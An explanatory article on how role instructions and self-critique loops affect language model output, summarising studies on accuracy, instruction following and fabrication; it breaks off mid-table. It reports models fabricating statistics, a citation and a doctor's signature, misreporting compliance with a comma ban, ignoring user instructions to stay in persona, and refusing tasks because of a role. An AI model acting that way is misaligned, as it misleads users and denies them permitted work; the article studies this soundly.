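# How role instructions and self-critique loops affect the quality of language model output

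## What are role instructions and self-critique loops, and what counts as lower quality?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next after the text it has received, called the prompt. A prompt may contain a question, a document, examples, format rules or any mix of these, and its wording affects the output. People use two especially common additions to prompts in the hope of improving that output. A role instruction, also called a persona, tells the model who to be, as in "You are an experienced cardiologist." A self-critique loop has the model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, once or several times. Whether these additions improve the output depends on the task and, to a surprising degree, on what people count as better.

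### Prompts, system prompts and sampling

Most commercial models accept instructions in two places. The developer of an application writes a system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, and the user then types messages. Google's *Use system instructions* lists setting a persona first among the uses of a system prompt. OpenAI calls the system prompt a "developer message", and its *Prompt engineering* compares it to a function definition in a computer program and the user's message to the function's inputs. Developer messages take priority over user messages. A role instruction can go in either the system prompt or a user message.

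The same prompt rarely gives the same answer twice. Google's *Prompt design strategies* explains why with the unfinished sentence "The dog jumped over the". The model first computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), such as 0.77 for "fence", 0.12 for "ledge" and 0.03 for "blanket". The software can always take the most likely token, but it usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, so "ledge" turns up about one time in eight. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats, so one unusual pick can change the rest of the answer. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.77 at every step, sampling would pick it twenty times in a row only about once in 190 tries.

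A setting called temperature, T, controls the randomness. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 raises the odds of "fence" over "ledge" from about 6 to 1 to about 41 to 1. Users of recent models have less and less control over temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists it among the settings that developers must leave out, and Google strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 at 1.0. If someone tries two prompts once each and prefers the second answer, the difference may be due to chance.

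### One task, three prompts

Suppose someone wants instructions for bleeding a radiator, that is, letting out trapped air.

| Version | Text sent to the model |
|---|---|
| Plain | Explain how to bleed a radiator. Use at most 45 words. |
| With a role | You are an experienced heating engineer. Explain how to bleed a radiator. Use at most 45 words. |
| With a self-critique loop | Explain how to bleed a radiator. Use at most 45 words. *Next request:* List the weaknesses of this draft. *Next request:* Rewrite the draft to fix them. |

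The plain version, or baseline prompt, gives the task without the instruction being tested. The role version adds one sentence to it. The self-critique loop keeps the same task but runs the model three times. The model writes a draft, takes that draft as input and criticizes it, then takes the criticism as input and writes a revision, which the user keeps.

As written, the loop is unaided self-correction, because the model has only the task and its own draft to work from. If a person or a program reported that the draft ran to 51 words, the rewrite would be guided refinement, in which the model is told what is wrong. A coding model that runs tests on its own program also gets outside information, from the test results. Discussions of "self-correction" often mix these cases, but fixing a bug with the help of test results is no evidence that the model would have found it by rereading.

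A task is open-ended here if many different texts would be acceptable. Examples include explaining how to bleed a radiator, writing an essay, giving advice and translating. A multiple-choice question is much easier to score because it has only one right option.

### Why people expected both to help

The argument for role instructions is that training on vast amounts of text teaches a model which words tend to go together. Google compares the result to a sophisticated autocompletion tool. Cardiologists write more accurately about heart failure than the average person online, so naming a cardiologist in the prompt should make accurate text more likely. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a test of the idea from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, similarly explains that personas are statistically associated with approaches that are more likely to give correct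 answers. The weakness of this argument is that an expert's tone is also a pattern in text, and a model could pick up the tone without getting any more of the facts right.

Model developers also recommended roles. In December 2025, Basil and colleagues cited examples from all three large American developers: Google's advice to "assign a role", an Anthropic template for an expert tax analyst, and an OpenAI prompt that began with a world-class Python developer. The strongest recommendation was on an older, undated Anthropic page, which called role prompting the most powerful way to use system prompts and promised "enhanced accuracy" in complex work such as legal analysis. In the page's sample answers, the model called a software contract "standard" when it had no role, but advised against signing it when given the role of general counsel at a Fortune 500 technology company.

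This contrast is weak evidence that the role produced the sterner answer. The second prompt also explained that the contract covered the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. Either addition might have produced the sterner answer without a role, and the page shows only one answer to each prompt.

The case for self-critique rests mostly on an analogy with people, who improve their writing by revising it, often because they notice on a second reading what they missed while composing. Revision may also help a model because it produces text from left to right and cannot change earlier words, but has the whole draft available as input on a second pass. The practice is widespread. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes draft, review and refinement as the most common way of chaining prompts (feeding the output of one request into the next).

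Prompts often combine role instructions with self-critique loops. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* page includes a sample prompt for building websites that opens with "You are a world class web developer", then asks for a private scoring rubric and repeated attempts until the result reaches the highest standard in every category. A later copy of the page, updated for GPT-5.6, still includes this prompt. A developer who likes the resulting website can't tell whether the role, the rubric or the repetition made it good.

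### What the developers' guides recommend now

In its current guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, Anthropic describes a role as a way to focus the model's behavior and tone. Anthropic says one sentence is enough to have an effect, but it no longer promises accuracy in the section on roles. It does claim in the same guide that asking the model to verify its answer against stated test criteria "catches errors reliably", especially in coding and mathematics. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which already verifies its work well. Anthropic tells developers to delete such requests for that model because they lead to excessive checking, which uses extra time and tokens.

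OpenAI's advice on roles has varied from guide to guide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from April 2026, suggests starting a prompt with a role of one or two sentences that defines the model's function, context and job rather than flattering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported this as a comeback for role definitions, which some users had written off as unnecessary or even counterproductive. OpenAI's *Prompting*, from around June 2026, assigns role and tone to the system message. In the later *Using GPT-6* and the guide for GPT-6.2, the company's newest model as of December 2026, the sample prompts deal with writing style, persistence and coding conventions, and none assigns a role. Neither guide advises against roles, so OpenAI may have left them out only because other problems seemed more pressing.

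Google recommends personas to general users but is more cautious about them with developers. For general users, Grow with Google's *Prompting best practices* (20 March 2026) builds prompts from persona, context, format and task, and an undated Google leaflet of the same title defines the persona as "the expertise you want AI to draw from". For developers, an undated Google page lists the persona as an optional component that can influence style and tone. In its guide to Gemini 3, a model released in November 2025, Google warns that the model adheres closely to its persona and will sometimes ignore instructions in order to stay in it. Yet a 2026 Google template for the same family opens with a role and includes a step in which the model reviews its own output.

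### How researchers measure quality

For questions with one right answer, researchers measure the share of answers that match a key. One of the question sets Basil and colleagues used was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field score 65% on it. Basil and colleagues ran every question 25 times with each prompt, for a total of 4,950 runs per prompt and model. Accuracy also depends on how many runs must be right for a question to count as correct. A model that is right in 15 of 25 runs passes if a majority is enough but fails if every run has to be right. Basil and colleagues used both standards and one in between.

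An open-ended task has no answer key, but a program can still check some of what the user asked for. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules of IFEval, a public test of instruction following, to check word counts, the number of sections, required or forbidden keywords, the language of the response and fixed closing phrases. Strict instruction following is the share of responses that meet every such constraint in the prompt, so a response that meets four out of five counts as a failure. The program applies the rules consistently but checks nothing else, so nonsense of the right length would pass a word-count check.

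For the rest, a person or a language model has to read the text. In checklist scoring, the reader answers yes-or-no questions written for the task, such as whether the instructions mention letting the radiator cool. The reader is often an LLM judge, a second language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two. LLM judges are quick and cheap, but they have their own biases. Human raters are slower and more expensive, and they disagree with one another, but for advice or an essay, the other measures are usually meant to approximate their opinion.

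Checklist scores depend on who writes the checklist and which prompt it is based on. Ji and colleagues generate theirs from the version of the task without a role and apply it to both answers. An LLM judge marks each item, and the pass rate is converted to a score from 1 to 5. A checklist based on the cardiologist prompt would reward sounding like a cardiologist. The paper's style scores do come from the role version, so they are reported only for answers with a role. Its "non-fabrication" score penalises citations, statistics and names that an answer asserts without support, but the judge looks nothing up, so an answer could lose points for a correct figure.

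An invented example shows what happens when someone adds such scores together. Say the plain radiator prompt produces this:

> Turn the heating off and let the radiator cool. Hold a cloth under the small valve at the top. Turn the valve slowly with a radiator key. Air will hiss out. When water appears, close the valve.

And the heating-engineer prompt produces this:

> The system should be off and cool before you bleed the radiators, starting with the lowest one. Opening the bleed screw a quarter turn lets the air out, and you can close it once water runs steadily. Afterwards, the boiler gauge on a sealed system should read 1 to 1.5 bar cold. If it reads lower, you can top up through the filling loop.

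| | Plain | With a role |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (1–5) | 2 | 4 |
| Clarity for a beginner (1–5) | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Length (limit 45 words) | 37, pass | 51, fail |

The two texts have the same average score, although they would suit different readers. The role version leads the plain one 3.7 to 3.0 if depth counts double, but trails it 3.3 to 4.0 if clarity does. The role version fails the length check whatever the weights. Whether the role helped depends on what the text is for.

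### Paired comparisons and what a lower score means

Tasks usually differ in difficulty by much more than prompts differ in effect. Imagine three tasks that score 4.6, 3.1 and 2.2 with the baseline prompt and 4.4, 2.9 and 2.0 with a role. The role costs 0.2 points every time, but a researcher who tried the two prompts on different tasks would lose that difference in a spread of more than two points. A paired comparison runs the same task with and without one change and subtracts:

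*d* = score with the addition − score without it

Task difficulty affects both scores, so it cancels out in *d*, and the average of *d* over many tasks estimates the effect of the addition. Random variation from sampling still affects *d*, which is one reason Google advises repeating an evaluation several times with the same settings and warns against being misled by small samples.

To hold everything but the role constant, Ji and colleagues started from real conversations in which users had assigned a role and rewrote each request in two versions with the same content, language, length and constraints. They discarded tasks that depended on the role or still hinted at it. They then continued each conversation for three to five turns with a simulated user. Only the opening prompts are closely matched, because the simulated user responds to what the model writes and the two conversations diverge.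 Ji and colleagues therefore treat later turns as a comparison of whole conversations, not as the isolated effect of the role.

If a clean comparison shows a drop, it shows only that these outputs scored lower on this measure with this prompt. A role instruction changes nothing inside the model, and deleting it brings the old results back. To show that the model itself is less capable, an evaluator would have to make a serious attempt to draw out its best performance, known as elicitation, and still see it fail. Without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a model can achieve, according to the British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The institute's list of elicitation techniques includes set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another.

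Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change with the wording or framing of the prompt. A related measure, accessibility, is the share of equivalent wordings of a question on which the model succeeds. A model that answers correctly under seven of ten wordings has the ability being tested, but a tester who uses one of the other three will record a failure.

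## Does telling a model it is an expert make its answers more accurate?

On questions with a checkable answer, an expert role usually makes little difference to accuracy, and nobody has found a way to reliably predict when it will help. Ji and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe the effects as small, uneven from question to question and hard to predict. A few studies report large gains or losses, but several of the largest seem to have causes other than expertise.

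### 162 roles on factual questions

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects and four options per question. The roles included 112 occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss. Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer") and others told it who it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question.

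None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. For two of the models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, no role made a significant difference. Roles that matched the field of the question beat roles that didn't by only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. Telling the model that it was talking to a person in a given role worked slightly better than telling it that it was that person, which counts somewhat against the idea that the model needs to play the expert.

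Zheng and colleagues then tried to pick a good role for each question automatically. To estimate the upper limit, they used the answer key to choose the best of the 162 roles for each question, which raised accuracy significantly. No method that worked without the answer key raised it nearly as much. They trained one program to recognize the question's field, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and another to predict the best role directly. They also tried the role whose wording most resembled the question. Most of these methods barely beat a randomly chosen role, and for Qwen they did worse. The upper limit probably also overstates how much roles can help, because with 162 tries at a four-option question, one may well produce the right answer even if the roles only change the output at random.

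Any change to a prompt can shift the results a little, so some of these differences might come from the wording rather than the role. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) checked this by comparing a different set of 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models, including GPT-4. Scores varied more across the roles than across the paraphrases, so roles do have effects of their own. But on MMLU overall, averaged across the models, the prompt with no role ranked ahead of every role.

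Expert roles did better on questions in their own fields, except in medicine. The psychologist role ranked first on psychology questions, where the prompt with no role ranked third. On health questions, the prompt with no role ranked first, while eleven medical roles had an average rank of about 59. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that expert roles can help on the narrow subjects they fit but make answers worse on others, and that even the narrow benefit is unreliable.

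### Harder questions, 25 runs each

In the Wharton study, Basil and colleagues tested six models on harder questions, from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a tougher successor to MMLU. The roles they assigned included experts in the question's field, experts in another field, and people who would know little about the subject, such as a layperson or a toddler.

Expert roles that matched the question's subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better with them. Expert roles that didn't match mostly made marginal differences and sometimes lowered accuracy. Low-knowledge roles often lowered it. It is evidently easier to lower a model's accuracy with a role like toddler than to raise it with one like physicist. One plausible reason is that developers already train models to answer as well as they can, so telling a model it is an expert adds little.

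A study that finds "no significant difference" may still have missed a small one. Running each question 25 times removes most of the randomness in individual answers, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If the effect of a role varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average effect would have a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 points. A study of this size can rule out the dramatic improvement once promised in prompt guides, but it could miss a gain of one point.

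### When the role leads to a refusal

When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role that didn't match the questions, its accuracy fell, largely because it sometimes declined to answer them. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that is right on 70% of the questions it answers but refuses one in five scores only 56%. A developer who sees only the final score could wrongly conclude that the role had made the model worse at law or chemistry.

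Refusals also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Luz de Araujo and Roth found very different refusal rates for roles that mean the same thing, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person". They also cite earlier research in which a model cast as a physically disabled person said it could not do mathematical calculations. These were mostly demographic roles rather than mismatched experts, but in both cases the model seems to act out a limitation it associates with the character.

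A role can also make a model give its answer in the wrong form. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave six models the role of a poet on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each. Gemma2-9B fell from 55.5% with its best expert role to 3.9%. Guessing would score about 20%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could recognize, rather than just getting worse at algebra. The role of a politician slightly raised the scores of two OpenAI models on the same problems.

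### Do roles interfere with recall?

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) makes the strongest claim that expert roles do harm. In its main comparison, on MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a minimal role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician," and 66.3% with a detailed role of about 150 tokens. On the full exam of 14,042 questions, the minimal role would mean about 500 fewer correct answers than no role.

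They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks in eight categories. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. With long expert roles, scores rose in five categories: information extraction (+0.65), science and engineering (+0.60), reasoning (+0.40), writing and roleplay. Scores fell in coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10).

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each skill. It learns facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and learns tone, format and refusal of harmful requests in later training on instructions. They suggest that a role activates an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, so it improves style but makes factual answers less accurate.

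Hu and colleagues offer this only as "a possible explanation". It is consistent with their findings that longer roles reduced accuracy more and that accuracy fell further in models that developers had tuned more heavily to obey system prompts. But they did not look inside the models to see whether recall was being suppressed, and they report no comparison with neutral text of the same length, so extra text of any kind might have done the same damage. It is also easy to sort their categories to fit the explanation once the results are known. Science questions need facts as much as humanities questions do, yet accuracy rose in science and fell in the humanities. In their example of a mathematical failure, the model had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It answered correctly (35/36) without a role but miscounted the outcomes with one, which is a failure of reasoning rather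 than memory.

The results for individual models raise further doubts about how much of the loss comes from expertise.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Role chosen for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | (no default to remove) | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
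| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 34.4 |

Every model did worse with a role. However, a role placed in the system prompt normally replaces the default text there, and deleting that text alone lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points and accounts for nearly all of R1-Llama's loss. Only the science and humanities questions had a matched expert role. For the social sciences and the remaining subjects, Hu and colleagues used a general "helpful assistant" role instead. Qwen scored exactly the same in science and the humanities with the matched expert as without it, so its whole loss came from the subjects with the general role.

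Llama's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the same stand-in role left it at 68.0% on the remaining subjects. It's hard to see how a role could remove a model's knowledge of economics and psychology but not of the other subjects. The scoring method may partly explain the drop. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, rather than having it write an answer. A role could distort those probabilities without changing the answer the model would give if it could work through the question. Still, Llama also lost about 14 points in both science and the humanities, where it did have a real expert role, so the stand-in doesn't explain all of the harm.

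The claimed benefit for writing is weaker than the claimed harm to recall. In the comparison of five models, the matched role raised only Qwen's writing score, from 7.20 to 7.30, and lowered the other four. Each category has just ten tasks, and the reported error on Qwen's score is about half a point. Qwen's best writing score, 8.10, came with an empty system prompt and no role.

The safety result is firmer, although it doesn't involve expertise in the usual sense. Giving the model the role of a "safety monitor" raised its refusal rate for harmful requests on one test, JailbreakBench, from 53.2% to 70.9%, an increase of 14 of the 79 prompts. The role of about five tokens achieved half of that gain. In the comparison of five models, refusals on this test also rose for Llama but didn't change for Mistral. The two R1 models refused none of these requests with or without the role. Hu and colleagues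 attribute this to a later round of training that had destroyed the models' earlier safety training, so the role had nothing to amplify.

To keep the benefits of roles without the losses, the researchers built a system called PRISM, which learns when to behave as if it had a role. The model generates questions for each of 12 roles and answers each question with and without the role. It then compares the two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and counts the role as better only if the answer given with the role wins both times. The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that reproduces the role's behavior without the role text. They also train a gate that reads each new question and switches the adapter on or off.

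PRISM raised Qwen's overall score from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 for ordinary expert prompts. Although PRISM was designed to get the most out of roles, it scored the same on MMLU as the model with no role, because the gate left the adapter off for about 94% of the questions. Hu and colleagues tested PRISM only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

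The first version of PRISM showed that a model can misjudge whether a role improves its answers. In that version, the model scored each answer separately. Mistral gave higher scores to its answers in the mathematician role in 68 of 100 cases, but the independent judge's scores showed that the role had lowered its mathematics result from 9.05 to 6.10. Mistral had been giving higher scores to longer, more elaborate answers, including wrong ones.

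### What a role ought to do

Most studies in this area measure how roles affect accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) first sets out three requirements for what a role should do, then tests nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each requirement has its own measure. The first two measures use a role's advantage, which is the paired difference in accuracy with and without the role.

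An expert in the subject should have an advantage of zero or more. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, should have no effect, so the researchers took the lowest advantage among 12 names or six colors and checked whether it was zero. Finally, accuracy should follow the stated level of expertise, with a graduate doing better than someone who only finished primary school. They measured this by ranking the roles by accuracy and comparing the ranking with the expected one:

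*τ* = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

*τ* is 1 when the order matches perfectly and −1 when it is completely reversed. If three roles should rank low, middle, high but the lower two swap places, two pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so *τ* is 1/3.

| Demand | How far the models met it |
|---|---|
| Experts should help, or at least do no harm | Met on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert |
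| Irrelevant details should not matter | Often failed: a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually a drop |
| Accuracy should follow stated expertise | Education: met on 51% to 88% of tasks by the largest Llama and Gemma models, rarely by the others. Field and degree of specialization: usually no significant pattern |

The high success rates for expert roles include tasks where the role made no significant difference, so a role that never had any effect would score 100%. Llama-3.1-70B showed the most improvement, doing significantly better on 37% of tasks when its role named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history rather than history. With very narrow expert roles, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Across models, expert roles tended to help or make no difference in history, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering.

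The irrelevant details lowered scores by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Picking the worst of 12 names will turn up some drops by chance, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a significant loss when they averaged over all the names and colors. Larger models were no more robust than small ones. Adding "Your name is Alexander" to a prompt for a mathematics tutor may therefore make its answers less accurate.

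Stated expertise had a real but small effect overall. Each step up in education raised scores by an average of 0.7 points, and each step up in specialization by 0.8. A closer match between the expert's field and the task added only 0.2 points per step, consistent with the small effect Zheng and colleagues found. A model that adjusts its performance to the stated expertise will also do worse when given a low-knowledge role, so the lower scores that Basil and colleagues often found with such roles may reflect the model doing what the user asked.

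Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to fix these failures. In one version, they stated in the prompt that irrelevant attributes should not affect answer quality. In another, the model answered without a role and then revised its answer in character. These methods made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, less sensitive to names and colors without making expert roles less effective. On the smaller models, they increased the number of tasks on which roles hurt performance.

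### The evidence that roles help

The best-known early result in favor of roles comes from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), which tested the version of ChatGPT then available on 12 sets of reasoning problems. Roles matched or beat the plain prompt on nearly all of them. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words.

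According to the paper, the role prompted the model to reason step by step. On the letter puzzle, ChatGPT tended to answer immediately when given the plain prompt, but went through the words one at a time when given the role of a teacher. Adding only "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 53.2%, and on two other puzzles this phrase worked better than the role. But the role did better than the phrase on nine of the 12 sets, including arithmetic problems on which ChatGPT already reasoned in steps, so the role seems to have done more than prompt step-by-step reasoning.

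The role prompts may have added something other than expertise. They also described the task. For the letter puzzle, they described an "excellent teacher" who taught students to make a new word from the last letters of words. The prompts then included a reply the researchers had picked from several samples, in which the model accepted the role. Newer models usually reason in steps without being asked, which removes at least one way a role could help.

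In October 2026, Khan and colleagues published the largest recent study supporting role prompts. They told 20 models to use their knowledge as an expert in some profession and to think step by step, and tested them on seven sets of questions. They compared this prompt with two baselines, one with "Let's think step by step" and one without it. The role prompt beat the stronger baseline in about two-thirds of cases.

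This result is weaker than it sounds because Khan and colleagues report only the best role prompt for each model and question set. They tested most of the open-weight models with two roles, each in three positions in the prompt, and compared these six role prompts with two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good and differed only by luck, a role prompt would still score highest three times out of four. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no paired significance tests and that small gains should not count as proof of superiority.

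Their largest gain, in which Gemma3-12B went from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, is too large to be luck. But the baseline score is suspiciously close to guessing, given that the same model solved 85% of another set of mathematical word problems with the same baseline prompt. The scoring program took the first text that looked like a valid answer, so it may have picked the wrong letter from correct solutions. On a set of elementary science questions, the same model fell from 85.4% with the plain prompt to 51.4% with its best preset role.

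A smaller experiment in the same paper is more persuasive because it tests the role alone, without a request to think step by step. All six models did better on trivia questions, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, but four did worse on the science questions. The roles had already done well in the main experiment, which biases the test somewhat in their favor. Still, the trivia gain in all six models suggests that a well-chosen role can sometimes help a little, and it counts against the idea that roles always reduce factual accuracy.

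An average can also hide many changes in individual answers. In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) had a model choose a suitable job for each question, then compared its answers with and without that role. On the 254 problems of AQuA, the role corrected 40 wrong answers (15.75%) and made 35 right answers wrong (13.78%). The net gain of 2 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Some answers would also have changed between two runs of the same prompt.

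Whether a role helped or hurt accuracy depended on the model. Llama 3 did worse with a role on seven of 12 question sets, while GPT-4 did better on seven and worse on four. Scores varied even between roles with nearly the same meaning. When Kim and colleagues tried "Math teacher", "Mathematician" and "Math Tutor" with Llama 3 on AQuA, the scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points.

Since the role and the plain prompt fail on different problems, Kim and colleagues proposed running both and letting the model judge which answer is better. For GPT-4, this raised average accuracy by 9.98 points over the plain prompt. About 6 of those points came from the last-letter puzzle, where the plain prompt scored 19.8% and the role without judging achieved most of the gain. The method also needs several runs per question, which could instead be used to repeat the same prompt and take the most common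 answer. With GPT-4 on AQuA, combining the role and plain answers beat this kind of vote, 76.9% to 70.9%, but with Llama 3 the combination scored 54.1%, below the 60.6% from a vote among five answers to the plain prompt.

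## What does a role instruction change in open-ended answers?

A role can change a longer answer a great deal, though it rarely affects whether a model picks the right option in an exam. Given a role, most models write longer, more detailed and more specialized answers, but these tend to be less clear and more often break explicit instructions such as a word limit. Two studies from 2026 measured this trade-off, one using requests from real conversations and the other using questions written for the study.

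### Pairs built from real requests

Ji and colleagues took the conversations behind their matched pairs from ShareGPT90K and WildChat, two public collections of people's exchanges with chatbots, so people had chosen the roles, such as cardiologist, analyst or medical researcher, for their own purposes. The researchers added the same one to three constraints to both versions of each request, with and without the role. Typical constraints were to use no commas, write exactly eight sentences or end with a set phrase. The researchers left out constraints that clashed with the task or with each other, so a failure should reflect the model's behavior rather than an impossible request.

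This produced about 1,340 pairs for each of eight models. A program checked the constraints, and an LLM judge scored everything else with checklists of three to seven questions per quality. Depth means going beyond generic explanation, for example by setting priorities and discussing trade-offs and unusual cases. Procedure means a plan, table or piece of code is complete enough to use. The last three columns show how much a role changed each score on a 1-to-5 scale.

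| Model | Answers meeting every constraint, without → with a role | Depth | Procedure | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 |
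| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Strict instruction following fell in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The models that followed instructions best without a role generally lost the most, and all eight ended up between 52% and 60%. Roles seem to have made much the same constraints hard for every model. Something in how the researchers built the role prompts may also have had this effect.

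The gains varied far more. In the four Qwen models, depth rose by nearly a full point, which Ji and colleagues report as 18 to 20 percentage points. The smallest Qwen went from passing about 39% of the checklist's depth questions to about 64%. Llama barely gained any depth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained none. Claude's scores for procedure and for the correctness of its claims both fell by about 0.23, so a role made its answers worse on nearly all of these measures. Claude had as much room to improve in depth as the largest Qwen, since both scored about 3.25 without a role.

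### Which constraints broke

Role instructions interfered most with constraints on the content of the answer: required keywords, banned words, the number of times a word should appear, length limits and fixed closing phrases. They interfered less with requirements for titles and section labels. A model has to write a title only once, but it has to follow a ban on commas in every sentence.

One user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and the prompt banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern, which had no commas. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a usage note, which together contained four commas. In the note, the model wrote that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. It had applied the rule only to the pattern.

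Ji and colleagues conclude that the explanatory habits of a professional role compete with the user's explicit instructions. That fits Google's warning that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores instructions to stay in its persona, and Gemini 3 Flash had one of the largest drops. How much the drop matters depends on how the answer is used. Someone copying the search pattern would hardly notice four commas in the explanation, but a program that expected only the pattern would fail.

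### Four extra words

In one example from the paper, a user asked for a framework and Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The response had to be exactly eight sentences long and end with a set phrase. Without a role, the model described a generic system that any data science tutorial might contain.

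The other version of the prompt added "as a data scientist". The model now suggested generating artificial examples of septic patients, because real ones are rare in the data, and using a method that shows clinicians why the system flagged a particular patient. It also warned that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can make the brain swell in patients with head injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

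The warning about fluids is medical knowledge, which a data scientist role shouldn't particularly elicit. In this case, the role may have led the model to work through the problem in more detail rather than mainly giving it access to a particular profession's knowledge.

Ji and colleagues told the judge to ignore formal constraints when scoring such answers, because the program checked those separately. An answer that exceeded an eight-sentence limit could therefore still get full marks for depth, and would have more room to earn them. Some of the measured gain in depth may come from answers that violated constraints. Comparing only the pairs in which both answers met every constraint would show how much.

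### Invented statistics and signatures

When the judge directly compared answers with and without a role, it preferred the role answer for depth 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. It preferred the role answer for non-fabrication, the score that penalizes specific claims made without support, only 22% to 36% of the time. These comparisons cover six of the models and exclude GPT-5.4 and Claude. The average non-fabrication scores in the table change little with a role, and GPT-5.4's improved slightly. Most answers contain no unsupported specific claims, so the averages are close to the maximum with or without a role and have little room to differ.

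Ji and colleagues sorted by hand 321 failures from the largest Qwen model, or 7.3% of its answers with a role. About a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were named people, organizations or other entities. The rest included software resources, studies and web links. Details like these make an answer sound expert, and a reader can't tell from the text which are real.

In an extreme case, a user asked for a long medical case study of a named patient, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, and its scores for depth and procedure rose from 1.0 to 5.0. Later in the conversation, it added an unsupported journal citation and an approval signature from a doctor at a named medical center. Its non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6. The refusal had scored a perfect 5.0 because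 it contained no claims, so a higher non-fabrication score doesn't always mean a better answer. Basil and colleagues saw the opposite effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a mismatched expert role caused refusals.

In the four Qwen models, non-fabrication dropped by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second turns and never recovered. Answers with a role scored lower than those without one at every turn. Part of the drop after the first turn comes from the scoring, because the judge considered the whole conversation so far at each turn, so a statistic invented in the first answer could count against the model again in the second. But the invented statistic also stays in the conversation, where later answers can build on it.

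### How well the results hold up

Qwen3.5-397B served as the judge, the simulated user, and one of the models under test. To check for favoritism, Ji and colleagues had three models from other companies score 200 pairs of its answers with the same checklists. The figures show how scores changed when a role was added.

| Judge | Depth | Procedure | Correctness | Consistency across turns | Non-fabrication |
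|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.08 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
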